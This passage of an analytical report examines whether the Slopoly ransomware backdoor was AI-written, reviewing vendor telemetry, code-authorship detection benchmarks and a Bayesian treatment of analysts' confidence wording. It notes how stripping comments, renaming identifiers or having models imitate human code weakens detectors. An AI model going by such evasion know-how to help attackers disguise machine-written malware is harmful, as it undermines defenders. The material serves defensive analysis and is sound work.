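Some of the files contained markers such as "[citation:3]", which Arctic Wolf attributes to the web-search mode of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. NVIDIA's page for the DeepSeek-R1 model reproduces the instructions behind these markers. The instructions number the search results and require the model to cite them in this form, next to the sentences they support.

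The citation marker therefore has a known cause, unlike tidy comments, which could have many. It does nothing useful in a program, and someone writing code by hand would have no reason to invent it. Finding one in Slopoly would have nearly settled whether a model was involved and suggested which one.

It would not have shown how much of the code the model wrote. An attacker might ask DeepSeek about one technique and paste the answer into a script they otherwise wrote themselves, or copy code that someone else got from DeepSeek. The instructions are also public, so another developer could use them with a different model.

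Filenames beginning with "deepseek_" are also useful evidence. Arctic Wolf thinks attackers exported code from the chatbot and kept the filenames. The prefix is better evidence than tidy comments but weaker than a citation marker, because anyone can choose a filename and criminals often borrow the names of AI products. More than half of the 92 files that Arctic Wolf reviewed by hand had the prefix. But it chose those files partly for their distinctive attribution markers, so the prefix may be much rarer in the full collection.

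One of the files, deepseek_rootkit, spreads between Linux servers and mines cryptocurrency. The name DeepSeek also appears in its log messages and installation paths. Bugs stop it from working as a rootkit, despite its name. This looks like another case of AI-generated malware being labelled as more capable than it is, as X-Force believed of Slopoly. However, Arctic Wolf describes the file as fully AI-generated and "self-named", so the name may be part of why Arctic Wolf thinks AI wrote it.

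Some files could not run. A common fault was an attempt to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were a Python library. Models sometimes invent libraries that sound plausible, and anyone who tested such a script would have seen it fail immediately. Slopoly worked, so X-Force could not use an error like this as evidence.

### What the count cannot show without a false positive rate

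Arctic Wolf does not say how many files it searched or what share of human-written files its rules wrongly match (the false positive rate). If the rules wrongly matched one human-written file in 100, a search of two million such files would produce 20,000 false matches, almost as many as the total Arctic Wolf found. At one in 10,000, the same search would produce only 200. The published count is consistent with either rate, and it can't show what share of all malware is AI-written.

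Arctic Wolf could estimate how often its rules wrongly flag human-written malware by running them on samples from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since nearly every match would be a mistake. The estimate might be too low for emojis, which programmers may use more often now, but it would still be very useful.

The 92 files that analysts read by hand can't supply the missing rate, because Arctic Wolf picked them all from the matches, and not at random. Its descriptions also raise doubts about whether all the malware it counted involved AI. It sorted the malware into 14 main families and gave each an "AI role", but the role for one family, a batch-file loader, is "third-party obfuscation tooling", which need not involve AI.

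Antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the 22,331 files at the time of collection. Arctic Wolf suggests that these files were evading detection or contained new code. Some may instead have been harmless, since people upload all kinds of suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal. Arctic Wolf does not explain how it ruled this out.

It also describes a surge in AI-assisted malware after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its monthly figures rise from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, but it gives no figures from before the release. The February 2025 figure may also cover only part of the month. February 2025 and February 2026 together total 1,476 files, about a normal month's worth, as expected if the 12-month window began and ended late in February.

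Checking by hand can change a count a great deal. For *Fake AI, real malware*, the security company Sophos reviewed 86 customer cases that it had tagged for AI involvement between July 2025 and June 2026, and confirmed only 34. In 25 of the others, harmless AI developer tools had set off alarms, and the remaining 27 merely contained an AI keyword. Sophos' tags described incidents, whereas Arctic Wolf's rules apply to code, so the two error rates could be very different.

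The tags also missed the cases most relevant to Slopoly. All 34 confirmed cases involved attackers exploiting AI brands or products, mostly with fake installers. Sophos had three cases in which attackers apparently used AI to make or test their tools, but its analysts found these through separate investigations.

In one of them, the analysts recovered the source code of a remote access trojan and its commit history, which recorded changes by an account named "claude" and by a person's account. At some point the project's internal name changed from "rat-agent" to the blander "svc". Such renaming is one reason to doubt X-Force's inference from Slopoly's variable names.

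### Few links to known groups

Arctic Wolf linked only about 1.4% of the files, or roughly 310, to known groups, and concludes that the overwhelming majority came from unknown or less skilled attackers. But an unknown attacker may be highly skilled. Arctic Wolf also does not say what share of ordinary malware in the same repositories it could link to a group, so the 1.4% figure may reflect how hard attribution is more than who uses AI.

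Someone who found Slopoly in a repository, without Hive0163's other tools, would have had far less evidence than X-Force did. The rules also mostly reveal careless attackers, as leaks and prompt logs do, so the count can't show that skilled groups seldom use AI.

### Twelve samples on customers' machines

Arctic Wolf described AI-assisted malware as routine, but Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) found little of it in real attacks. Unit 42 looked up 405 AI-linked samples in records from Palo Alto Networks' customers, and only 12 had appeared on protected machines. The report describes the rest as mainly research code, files that companies used to test their defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding.

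The records from those machines run only from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before the report came out and at least six months before X-Force found Slopoly. Any sample that attackers first used after June 2025 could not have been among the 12, and Unit 42 does not say how many of the 405 were that recent. Its statement that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal is therefore too strong. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* repeats the 97% figure without mentioning when the records end.

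Unit 42 also searched by hash. Slopoly's copies probably had different settings and therefore different hashes, so searching for one copy's hash would miss the others.

Unit 42 included any sample in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding, so a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename qualified. The total of 405 samples is therefore not a count of AI-written malware either.

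The same is true of the 12 samples that reached customers. One was a fake recipe application that appeared at more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 gives no evidence that a model wrote it. Unit 42 included another because attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded lures. The strongest case for AI-written code among the 12 is FunkSec, a ransomware family.

### FunkSec and the argument from pace

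Unit 42 says that seven versions of FunkSec reached customers' machines, and that the developer compiled them between 1 and 6 January 2025. (Its list of files has eight, and its total of 12 is correct only if the eighth is counted.) Several still contained project names such as "Darkzone" and "Darkfunk", which suggested that a developer was reworking the same code under different names. Unit 42 argues that the pace of seven builds in six days suggests LLM-assisted development.

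This argument doesn't depend on comments or other features of style, so it could work even on malware whose author had removed all such signs. But a build is only the result of running a compiler, which a programmer may do many times in one day, perhaps after changing a single setting. Unit 42 does not say how much code changed between the builds. The argument from pace was much stronger for VoidLink, which had 88,000 lines of code.

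Kaye told Zorz about a similar change in advertising fraud. Campaigns that once used tens of apps now use hundreds, and many look mass-produced. Hand coding explains this volume less easily than it explains seven builds of one program, though a good template could account for some of it.

There is better evidence that FunkSec's developer used AI. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) points out that the group's public scripts had detailed comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. This contrast is more informative than the number of comments because it suggests that the group had help writing them. X-Force could look for a similar contrast between Slopoly's comments and Hive0163's other writing.

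The group had also released a chatbot for malicious uses and published AI-generated text about its ransomware. Check Point Research thinks the group gave an AI the source code and posted its answer. If so, the text is weak evidence that AI wrote the ransomware, since a model can explain code it didn't write.

Kaspersky found generic comments such as "placeholder for actual check", and mismatched commands for different operating systems. The placeholder suggests that nobody finished the code, as one might expect if an inexperienced developer accepted a model's draft. Check Point's analysts also noticed repetitive code in the compiled program, which even called the routine that disables security twice in the same block, a mistake a beginner could make without AI.

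Together, the group's own statements, the contrast in its English and the placeholders make a good case for AI assistance, but the seven builds add little to it.

### Would a real attacker leave the log on?

Unit 42 says that many of the research samples contain "verbose debug logging that no operational threat actor would leave enabled". Slopoly is a counterexample, because IBM reports that it kept a detailed log, persistence.log, on a server during a real ransomware attack. VoidLink's developer also left debug messages in the malware, and Cisco Talos knew of VoidLink victims.

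IBM counts logging as a sign that a model wrote the code, while Unit 42 associates it with code that nobody has used in an attack. Both could be right about many samples, because researchers also use models to write demonstrations. But Unit 42 is wrong to say that no real attacker would leave such logging on.

Unit 42 also associates VirusTotal uploads from security research organisations with research code, and X-Force uploaded the public copy of Slopoly. An analyst who knew only the file and its upload history could easily mistake Slopoly for a demonstration. This mistake would not have changed Unit 42's count of 12 samples, which it found by checking customers' records, but it could affect how analysts interpret the other 393.

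The disagreement also weakens X-Force's use of the log as evidence. If experienced analysts can't agree on when real attackers keep detailed logs, X-Force needs more than its own experience to show that logging is unusual in human-written malware.

### The ransomware case that X-Force cites

In its Slopoly report, IBM says that Unit 42 had made "similar observations of AI use during ransomware engagements". IBM is referring to Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents from 2025.

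In one ransomware case in the report, investigators recovered scripts like this that the attackers had used to spread through the network, disable security products and deploy their ransomware across hundreds of systems. Unit 42 found several features "consistent with AI-assisted development": unusually thorough comments, variants that followed a template, and fallback methods for when a step failed. The report does not name the attackers or include the scripts.

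This supports X-Force's claim that other investigators were seeing similar code, but it doesn't show that either team was right about who wrote it, because both relied heavily on comments and neither reports any prompts or project files. Unit 42 is also more cautious, saying only "consistent with", and "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-generated".

In a second case in the report, the attackers' extortion messages were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and speed of reply. Unit 42 says they may have used AI or simply templates. The report doesn't give the share of Unit 42's ransomware cases that involved AI, so X-Force can't use it to show that such cases are common.

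Sophos was even more cautious about another ransomware attack. One PowerShell command had a uniform structure and detailed comments on each step, and the ransomware was crude enough to encrypt its own ransom note. Sophos said comments of any kind are rare in obfuscated malicious PowerShell, which supports X-Force's view of Slopoly's comments. But Sophos called the evidence circumstantial and warned against treating it as proof that AI wrote the ransomware. X-Force had similar evidence when it wrote that its analysis "strongly suggests" an LLM developed Slopoly.

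Unit 42's publications also differ on how far attackers had adopted AI. According to the incident report, attackers moved from experimentation to routine use during 2025, while the August study found mostly research code and tests. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, who directs its threat intelligence, said AI-enabled attacks seem more prominent in the media than they are. These views are compatible if attackers mostly use AI for small jobs, because a short script written with a model's help may never enter a collection of AI-linked malware.

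The incident report has stronger evidence of AI-written code in a case that did not involve ransomware. Unit 42 established through forensic analysis that an insider had used their company's AI assistant to write and debug a program for knocking systems offline. Because the assistant belonged to the victim, evidence of its use was probably much easier to obtain than anything on Hive0163's own machines.

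## How well AI-written code can be told from human code in controlled tests

Arctic Wolf has not published how often its rules match human-written malware, and X-Force gave no error rate for its judgment that Slopoly was likely AI-generated. Researchers can measure such rates only if they know whether a person or an AI wrote each sample, so they usually produce the AI-written samples themselves. They collect code that people wrote, ask models to write code for similar tasks, and label each sample as human or AI. They then train a classifier, a program that learns which features go with which label, and measure how often it labels new samples correctly.

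A classifier's score depends on how closely the test samples resemble the ones it was trained on. If both sets are answers to Python exercises, it can score well by learning the quirks of those exercises. A harder test includes programming languages, kinds of program or AI models that were missing from the training samples, which is closer to what an analyst faces with new malware.

Accuracy can mislead, because a classifier that labels everything human is 90% accurate if people wrote 90% of the samples. Many studies therefore report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms for each kind of author and weights each kind equally.

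### AICD Bench

*AICD Bench*, which Orel, Azizov and colleagues released in February 2026, was then the largest test of this kind. It has about two million code samples in nine languages (C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust), but none in PowerShell. The AI-written code comes from 77 models in 11 families, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The benchmark sets three tasks:

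- decide whether a person or a model wrote the code
- name the family of models it came from, or recognise it as human
- sort it into human code, AI code, hybrid code (which a model rewrote or completed) and adversarial code (which a model wrote to look human)

For the first task, detectors train on 500,000 solutions to programming problems, written in Python, Java and C++. The million test samples also include other languages, research code and general-purpose software. The detectors averaged a score of 0.63 when both the language and the kind of program were familiar. The average fell to 0.42 when only the language was new, and to 0.20 when only the kind of program was new.

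The purpose of the code therefore mattered more than its language. Orel and colleagues point out that research code often has extensive comments, while solutions to programming problems have few. A detector that has learned what is normal for one will misjudge the other, and an analyst could misjudge a backdoor in the same way. Language still mattered in *MultiAIGCD*, where detectors did worse on languages missing from their training and their scores dropped sharply on Go.

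Over the whole first task, random guessing scored 0.46, and the best of the trained detectors scored 0.43. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training but was told to reason before answering, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample. The researchers used standard detectors to try out the benchmark and were not aiming for the best possible score, so these figures are not the limit of what detectors can do.

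Later systems did better in a 2026 competition, SemEval Task 13. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a detector that scored 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the competition's test set, which included new languages and kinds of program. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) compares detectors built from language models of several sizes. Both the competition and AICD Bench build on *Droid* (2025), a collection of human and AI code.

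| Test | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| Orel and colleagues, human or AI, average detector | 0.63 | 0.21 (new languages and kinds of program) |
| Orel and colleagues, model family, average detector | 0.15 | 0.05 (new models) |
| Orel and colleagues, four kinds of code, average detector | 0.37 | 0.12 (new sources) |
| Chauhan and Nur, human or AI | 0.993 | 0.845 |
| *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, largest model | 0.996 | 0.789 |
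| *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, smallest model | 0.991 | 0.450 |

The detectors in the last two rows did almost equally well on familiar code, but one was nearly useless on unfamiliar code. A near-perfect score on familiar code is therefore a poor predictor of how a detector will do on other code.

Chauhan and Nur's detector missed only 6% of the AI samples in the test set, but it labelled 24% of the human ones as machine-written. Orel and colleagues found a similar imbalance: every detector they tried labelled some of the same human samples as AI-written, while no AI sample fooled all of them. Those human samples had no consistent signs of AI, such as verbose comments or repetitive patterns, but they were unlike the human code in the training set, as hand-written malware would also be.

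New models are less of an obstacle when a detector only has to determine whether any model wrote the code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained a detector on files from four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human files, it caught 79.4% of new files from those models and 80.1% of files from four models absent from its training data. However, the researchers generated both groups of files the same way, using descriptions of the same human programs.

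### Naming the model behind a program

Two teams in 2025 studied the narrower problem of identifying which model wrote a program already known to be AI-generated. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 4,000 tasks and collected 32,000 C programs. Their classifier distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with 97.56% accuracy. Choosing among five models from different companies, it was 95.40% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

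The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, so many test programs probably did nearly the same job as programs in the training set. Bisztray and colleagues also tried new prompts, and the classifier still recognised GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but they report its confidence in those answers, not its accuracy.

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models, each of which attempted 250 web-server tasks ten times. They report identifying which model wrote a program with 95.8% accuracy among five GPT models, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all 20, though their detailed results give 93.6% and 86.0% for the two larger groups. On 500 programs written for new tasks, accuracy among five models fell by only one or two percentage points.

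Both classifiers could only choose from a fixed list of models, and neither study included human code. Either classifier would therefore attribute a script to a model on its list even if a person or an unlisted model had written it.

AICD Bench's second task is more realistic because it includes human code and code from some models that were not in the training set. The best detector scored only 0.33. It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but 7% of those from DeepSeek's, and labelled almost half of the StarCoder family's samples as human. The high scores in the C and JavaScript studies therefore don't mean that X-Force could have named a model for Slopoly.

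### Do classifiers use the traits that analysts cite?

Classifiers in these tests use some of the signs on X-Force's list, including comments and variable names. Comments were the strongest cue in the C study. When the simpler classifiers had to tell GPT-4.1 code from GPT-4o code, comments changed their accuracy by two or three percentage points, while measures of program structure changed it by no more than about 0.4. Orel and colleagues found that naming patterns were central to separating human code from AI code.

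But comments do not consistently indicate whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Chauhan and Nur give an example in which GPT-4 explained each step of a short function, and their detector mistook it for a human tutorial. The detector also labeled a human programmer's terse function AI-written, partly because it had no comments. In AICD Bench, explanatory words and the double slash that starts a comment in many languages often led detectors to label human code AI-written when the kind of program was unfamiliar to them.

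X-Force's other signs have much less support:

- **Error handling:** In AICD Bench, it made detectors less likely to call code hybrid. This is not evidence that a model wrote the code.
- **Unused code:** Xu, Liu and colleagues' way of producing AI files removed code that never runs, so their test can't show whether a leftover function like Jitter is a sign of AI.
- **Logging and exaggerated descriptions:** None of these studies measured either one separately.

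Classifiers also use patterns that no analyst has cited. Tihanyi and colleagues compared how data moved through the JavaScript programs, such as which values each step depended on. Two programs by GPT-4o typically had a similarity of 0.46 on this measure, compared with 0.11 for a program by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5. Someone reading a single script could not see such a pattern, so a classifier's success does not show that the traits analysts look for are reliable.

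### Removing comments, changing names and reformatting

Xu and colleagues built their detector from two copies of a small language model, one trained further on human-written files and the other on AI-written files. For each word or symbol in a new file, the detector compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to it, then averages the results over the file. The average therefore reflects how comments are worded as well as how many there are.

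Comments mattered a great deal when false alarms had to be rare. Across all the kinds of AI-written and partly AI-written files in the study, the detector caught 47.1% at the setting that wrongly flagged 1% of human files. It caught 21.4% with comments left out of the calculation and 22.9% with comments alone. This supports X-Force's decision to pay attention to comments and shows how much evidence an attacker could remove by deleting them.

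At least one method depends less on comments. The detector in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) has a model guess the task the code was meant to solve before judging how predictable the code is. Its average score on one set of short Python exercises was still about 94 out of 100 after the researchers removed the comments. A backdoor is much longer than these exercises, and it may be harder to guess what its author asked for.

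Comments also help identify which model wrote the code. Without them, one classifier's accuracy in distinguishing among the five models in the C study fell from 92.65% to 85.45%.

Changing names lowered accuracy less. Tihanyi and colleagues used a standard tool to replace the names in their JavaScript programs with short, meaningless ones. Their classifier's accuracy at identifying which of 20 models wrote a program fell from 86.0% to 83.6%, and its accuracy among the five GPT models fell from 95.8% to 90.0%. Removing comments and spacing instead gave almost the same results. Heavier obfuscation lowered accuracy further, but the classifier still chose correctly among the 20 models 80% of the time after they partly reversed the obfuscation.

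If Slopoly's builder gave each copy new function names, an analyst would lose one of the signs that X-Force cited, but a well-trained classifier's accuracy might barely fall. As far as the published research shows, no such classifier exists for PowerShell backdoors.

Detection became only slightly less accurate when Xu and colleagues removed all indentation and blank lines and reduced other gaps to single spaces. The detector gave a randomly chosen file with AI code a higher score than a randomly chosen human file 84% of the time before the change and 80% afterwards. A simple test based on spacing alone did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The neat layout that analysts often mention is therefore weak evidence by itself.

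### When a person and a model both worked on the code

Detectors do much worse on files that mix human and AI code. Xu and colleagues' detector, again set to allow 1% false alarms, caught 74–80% of the files that a model wrote in full. It caught 31% of files where a model reworked parts of human code, 12% where a model completed a human's opening, and 6% where a model filled gaps in the middle. A version that examined the code in blocks of eight lines caught more of the last two kinds, but still only 26% and 11%.

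The researchers also tried their detector on a separate set of files that people and models had written together, in which AI-written passages were typically two lines long. The best version caught 19% of the files that contained AI code. When picking out the AI-written lines, it did only slightly better than guessing.

In AICD Bench, the best detector mistook 58% of hybrid samples for fully AI-written code and identified only 39% correctly. Most of these mistakes involved human programs that a Llama model had rewritten. This matters to the dispute over whether Slopoly is "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", because a detector might call it AI-generated even if a model had only rewritten an older script.

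In most of these tests, a model changed code that a person had written. The tests do not measure how easily a detector would recognise a script that a model wrote and an attacker then corrected by hand.

Attackers can also have a model imitate human code. *Droid* describes most existing detectors as "almost entirely unusable" against models trained to do this. Training detectors on such samples helps, but this again requires having the right kind of examples in advance. The best detector in AICD Bench, which was trained this way, correctly identified 72% of the adversarial samples and mistook only 7% for human code.

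### People judging code by eye

X-Force's analysts read Slopoly themselves, so tests of human readers are more relevant than tests of classifiers. The few such tests have had discouraging results. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), developers tried to tell ChatGPT's code from human code in a language they knew. They were right 50% of the time for Python and 49.75% for Java, which is no better than chance. They mistook 59% of ChatGPT's samples for human work and 42% of the human samples for ChatGPT's. They most often said they had judged by coding style, followed by the logic of the code.

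*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) tracked the eye movements of 28 developers as they checked and repaired code from a model. Developers who had not been told where the code came from might not realise that a model had written it. In interviews, 11 of the 28 praised its style and readability, and some mentioned its detailed comments and clear variable names. X-Force cited both of these traits, and many programmers evidently share its impression of AI code. The first study suggests that this impression may not help them much to recognise such code.

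Malware analysts may well do better than these developers. They know what malicious scripts usually look like, can take their time, and do not have to judge every sample. The code that models write has also changed since 2024. But experience helps people most when they find out whether they were right, and analysts seldom learn whether a script was AI-generated.

### No test covers PowerShell malware

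In the closest published work on PowerShell malware, Pianese and colleagues wrote a description of each script in their collection and had models write new scripts from such descriptions. They compared the real and generated scripts for similarity, quality and behaviour when run. They did not test whether a person or a program could tell the two apart, although they had most of the material for such a test.

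Anyone using their collection for this purpose would need to be careful. The researchers do not establish that people wrote all the real scripts, and they used an LLM to help make some of the most heavily obfuscated ones readable. They had also trained the models on real malware, so the generated scripts probably look more like real malware than an ordinary chatbot's would.

Xu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on false alarms. They ran their detector on 19,445 files from code repositories created before 2022, when models had written very little code. Depending on the version, the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files. No version flagged more than one of the 382 shell scripts, which do for Linux much of what PowerShell does for Windows. These results are encouraging, but the files were ordinary software, and false alarms reached 4.3% in one less common language.

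None of these studies tested analysts or other readers on malicious PowerShell that was known to be written by a human or an AI. The method X-Force used on Slopoly has no published error rate.

The benchmark error rates can't be applied to X-Force's judgment either. The false-alarm rates of 24% in the SemEval competition and 0.55–0.81% in Xu and colleagues' test come from different detection programs, code and settings, and neither measures how well an experienced analyst does. They are also averages over thousands of samples, so they can't show whether a particular script was misclassified. Slopoly is a poor match for those samples because it is a malicious script in a language they leave out, its author and any model behind it are unknown, and a builder had probably changed it before X-Force saw it.

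Xu and colleagues measured how much such a mismatch can reduce detection. On the *Droid* collection, which they had not used for training, the best version of their detector caught 14.5% of the samples with AI code while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. After they trained it on labelled samples from *Droid*, it caught 94.0%. They concluded that most of the difference between human and AI code in *Droid* came from how the collection was made, not from a general property of AI-written code. X-Force would need many similar backdoors, already known to be written by humans or by AI, to adapt a detector to Slopoly in the same way.

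## How confident the Slopoly finding can be

There is no measured error rate, so readers have to judge X-Force's confidence from its wording, which varies. X-Force calls Slopoly "likely AI-generated" at the start of IBM's report, but three sentences later it refers to "AI-generated malware such as Slopoly" with no hedge. In the technical analysis, it uses "strongly suggests", which is firmer than "likely". The heading above that analysis applies "likely LLM-generated" to the whole C2 framework, although X-Force recovered only the client.

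The unhedged sentence contains one of the report's main conclusions, that Slopoly shows how easily attackers can build new malware "in a fraction of the time it used to take". To support this, X-Force would need to know both who or what wrote Slopoly and how long the writing took, but it had no evidence of the writing time.

### What "likely" means

US intelligence agencies tie words like "likely" to probability ranges. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets these ranges in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. If X-Force uses "likely" in this sense, it should expect 20 to 45 of every 100 such judgements to be wrong.

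The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the analyst's grounds are for that judgment. For example, someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

X-Force does not appear to have published its own confidence scale, and its Slopoly report gives no confidence level for the judgement that the malware was likely AI-generated. The team does use confidence levels elsewhere, as in an earlier report where it assessed "with high confidence" how the operations of another group, Hive0051, had developed.

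Other security organisations do explain their terms. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, explains those used in its reports in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, which gives the same percentages as the directive. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* defines three levels of confidence. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmented or poorly corroborated. X-Force's judgement would probably fall near the border between moderate and low, because skilled analysts had the script but nothing outside it to support their reading.

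Readers need a published scale less to interpret "likely" than to interpret "strongly suggests". In a CIA survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts. "Strongly suggests" is not on the directive's scale, and readers could reasonably take it as stronger or weaker than "likely".

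ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, identify evidence that would change their judgement. IBM's report does neither for Slopoly's authorship. As a private company, IBM does not have to follow a directive for US agencies, but both steps would have helped readers interpret "likely".

### How the hedge was lost in retelling

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Slopoly, *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks*, states that the attackers developed the malware "with large language models" and does not contain the word "likely".

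The monitor classifies the attack as an AI incident because an AI system helped make the malware. If a person wrote Slopoly without AI, that reason does not hold. The monitor also says Slopoly enabled data theft, although X-Force never recovered the attackers' commands.

The summary and the explanation of the classification are both labelled "[AI generated]", so a model seems to have restated a tentative judgement about AI authorship as fact. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views, but any count of the entries will still include this one.

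Journalists tended to include the uncertainty in the text but not in the headline. Paganini (2026), in *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163's ransomware campaigns*, uses "AI-assisted" without qualification in the headline and opening, then adds "likely" a few paragraphs later. SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks* uses "believed to be" in its first sentence. It also lists "unusual code structure" among the signs X-Force noticed, but IBM's report does not mention that sign.

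IBM made it easy to repeat the claim that Slopoly is AI-generated without the "likely". The Hacker News kept the hedge in its own words but also quoted Mühr's unhedged sentence. The name also suggests AI generation, since it seems to combine "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "polymorphic".

### From traits to a probability

The probability that a model wrote a script depends on the share of comparable scripts that are AI-written (the base rate), how often the traits appear in AI-written scripts, and how often they appear in human-written ones. Nobody has measured any of these for PowerShell backdoors, so all the inputs below are illustrative.

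Suppose 30% of comparable scripts are AI-written, and Slopoly's traits appear in 60% of those and in 5% of human-written scripts. Out of 1,000 scripts, 300 would be AI-written, and 180 of these would have the traits. Of the 700 human-written scripts, 35 would also have them. A script with the traits would therefore have a probability of 180 in 215, or about 84%, of being AI-written.

This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of AI-written scripts with the traits and *f* the share of human-written scripts with them, then:

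probability = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Changing one input at a time shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Base rate (illustrative) | Traits in AI-written scripts (illustrative) | Traits in human-written scripts (illustrative) | Probability that a model wrote the script | Term in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 84% | Very likely |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% | Unlikely |
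| 30% | 60% | 20% | 56% | Likely |

The second row has the same script and traits as the first, but AI-written scripts are rare. Few people write this way, but their scripts still outnumber the AI-written ones, so a person is the more probable author. In the third row, more human authors share the traits than analysts expect. Malware source code from before LLMs often had plenty of comments, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

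The same formula gives the strength of evidence X-Force would need to justify "likely". In the first row, the traits are 12 times as common in AI-written scripts as in human ones. To reach 55%, the bottom of the range for "likely", they would need to be about three times as common if the base rate is 30%, and about 23 times as common if it is 5%.

### Five traits or one trait seen five times

An analyst can make a serious error by treating related traits as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the base rate of AI-written scripts is 30%, and a script has five traits, each three times as common in AI-written scripts as in human ones. Before considering the traits, the odds that a model wrote the script are 3 to 7. If the traits are independent, each multiplies the odds by three, so all five multiply them by 243 and raise the probability to about 99%.

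The traits are independent only if finding one doesn't make another more likely, both among scripts written by humans and among scripts written by models. Slopoly's traits almost certainly aren't independent, because several of them tend to occur together.

In the extreme case, all five traits reflect a single habit, such as writing tidy, professional code. The analyst should then multiply the odds by three only once, which gives a probability of 56%. The evidence looks the same as it would if the traits were independent, but the chance of being wrong rises from about 1% to 44%.

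Slopoly probably lies between these extremes. Its comments, log, error handling and variable names may count as little more than one independent trait. The "polymorphic" title is a different kind of clue, and the unused function adds almost nothing. If together they count as two independent traits, each favoring AI generation by three to one, the probability that AI generated the code is 79% with a base rate of 30%, close to the top of the range for "likely", but 32% with a base rate of 5%.

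### How much new code AI writes

Measurements suggest that 30% is realistic for ordinary software. Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to the work of about 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of the functions by developers in the US, 23–24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and less in Russia and China. In early 2026, DX, a company that studies developer productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the average answer was about 30%.

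Neither method is ideal. Developers may misjudge how much of their code a model wrote, and a classifier's estimate depends on its ability to tell AI code from human code, which is the ability in question here.

Counting only code whose developers declare their use of AI avoids both problems but misses undeclared use. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers projects that much other software depends on, and found that the share of changes with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share varies widely between kinds of software. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* found an AI agent's mark on 37.6% of public pull requests (proposed changes) in Swift and 26.7% in TypeScript in July 2026. *Agent or Human?* (2026) labels unmarked changes "human" but warns that their authors may still have used AI.

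These figures can't be used directly as the base rate for Slopoly, which has to be a share of scripts, because most of them count functions, changes or amounts of code. If AI writes 30% of all code, it might write three in ten scripts from start to finish, or three in ten lines of every script.

Criminals may also use AI differently from other programmers. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI was mostly replacing pasted code, error checking and cheat sheets, largely among people who could already program. Beginners got little out of it and preferred ready-made scripts. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins argues that most attackers are not adopting generative AI, because they can buy better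 tools as a service.

Both works support a base rate below 30% for malware in general. But Hughes and colleagues studied the open underground rather than organised crime groups, and they acknowledge that people who use AI well may have little reason to post about it. Hive0163 maintains private tools in several languages, so its developers resemble the skilled programmers who benefited most from AI. Cisco Talos also collected prompt logs showing that some attackers relied heavily on models.

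The developers' country could matter too. Amazon thought Interlock's attackers probably worked in the UTC+3 time zone, which includes Moscow but also Istanbul and Riyadh. Russian developers were slow to adopt AI in 2024, but Slopoly appeared more than a year after the measurements of that adoption ended.

A base rate of 5% therefore seems low for a new script by a capable group in early 2026, and 30% is plausible but unproven. If the base rate is in the upper part of this range, it is defensible to call Slopoly "likely" AI-generated. "Strongly suggests" is harder to defend, and calling it AI-generated without a hedge is not justified.

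### Other explanations for the whole script

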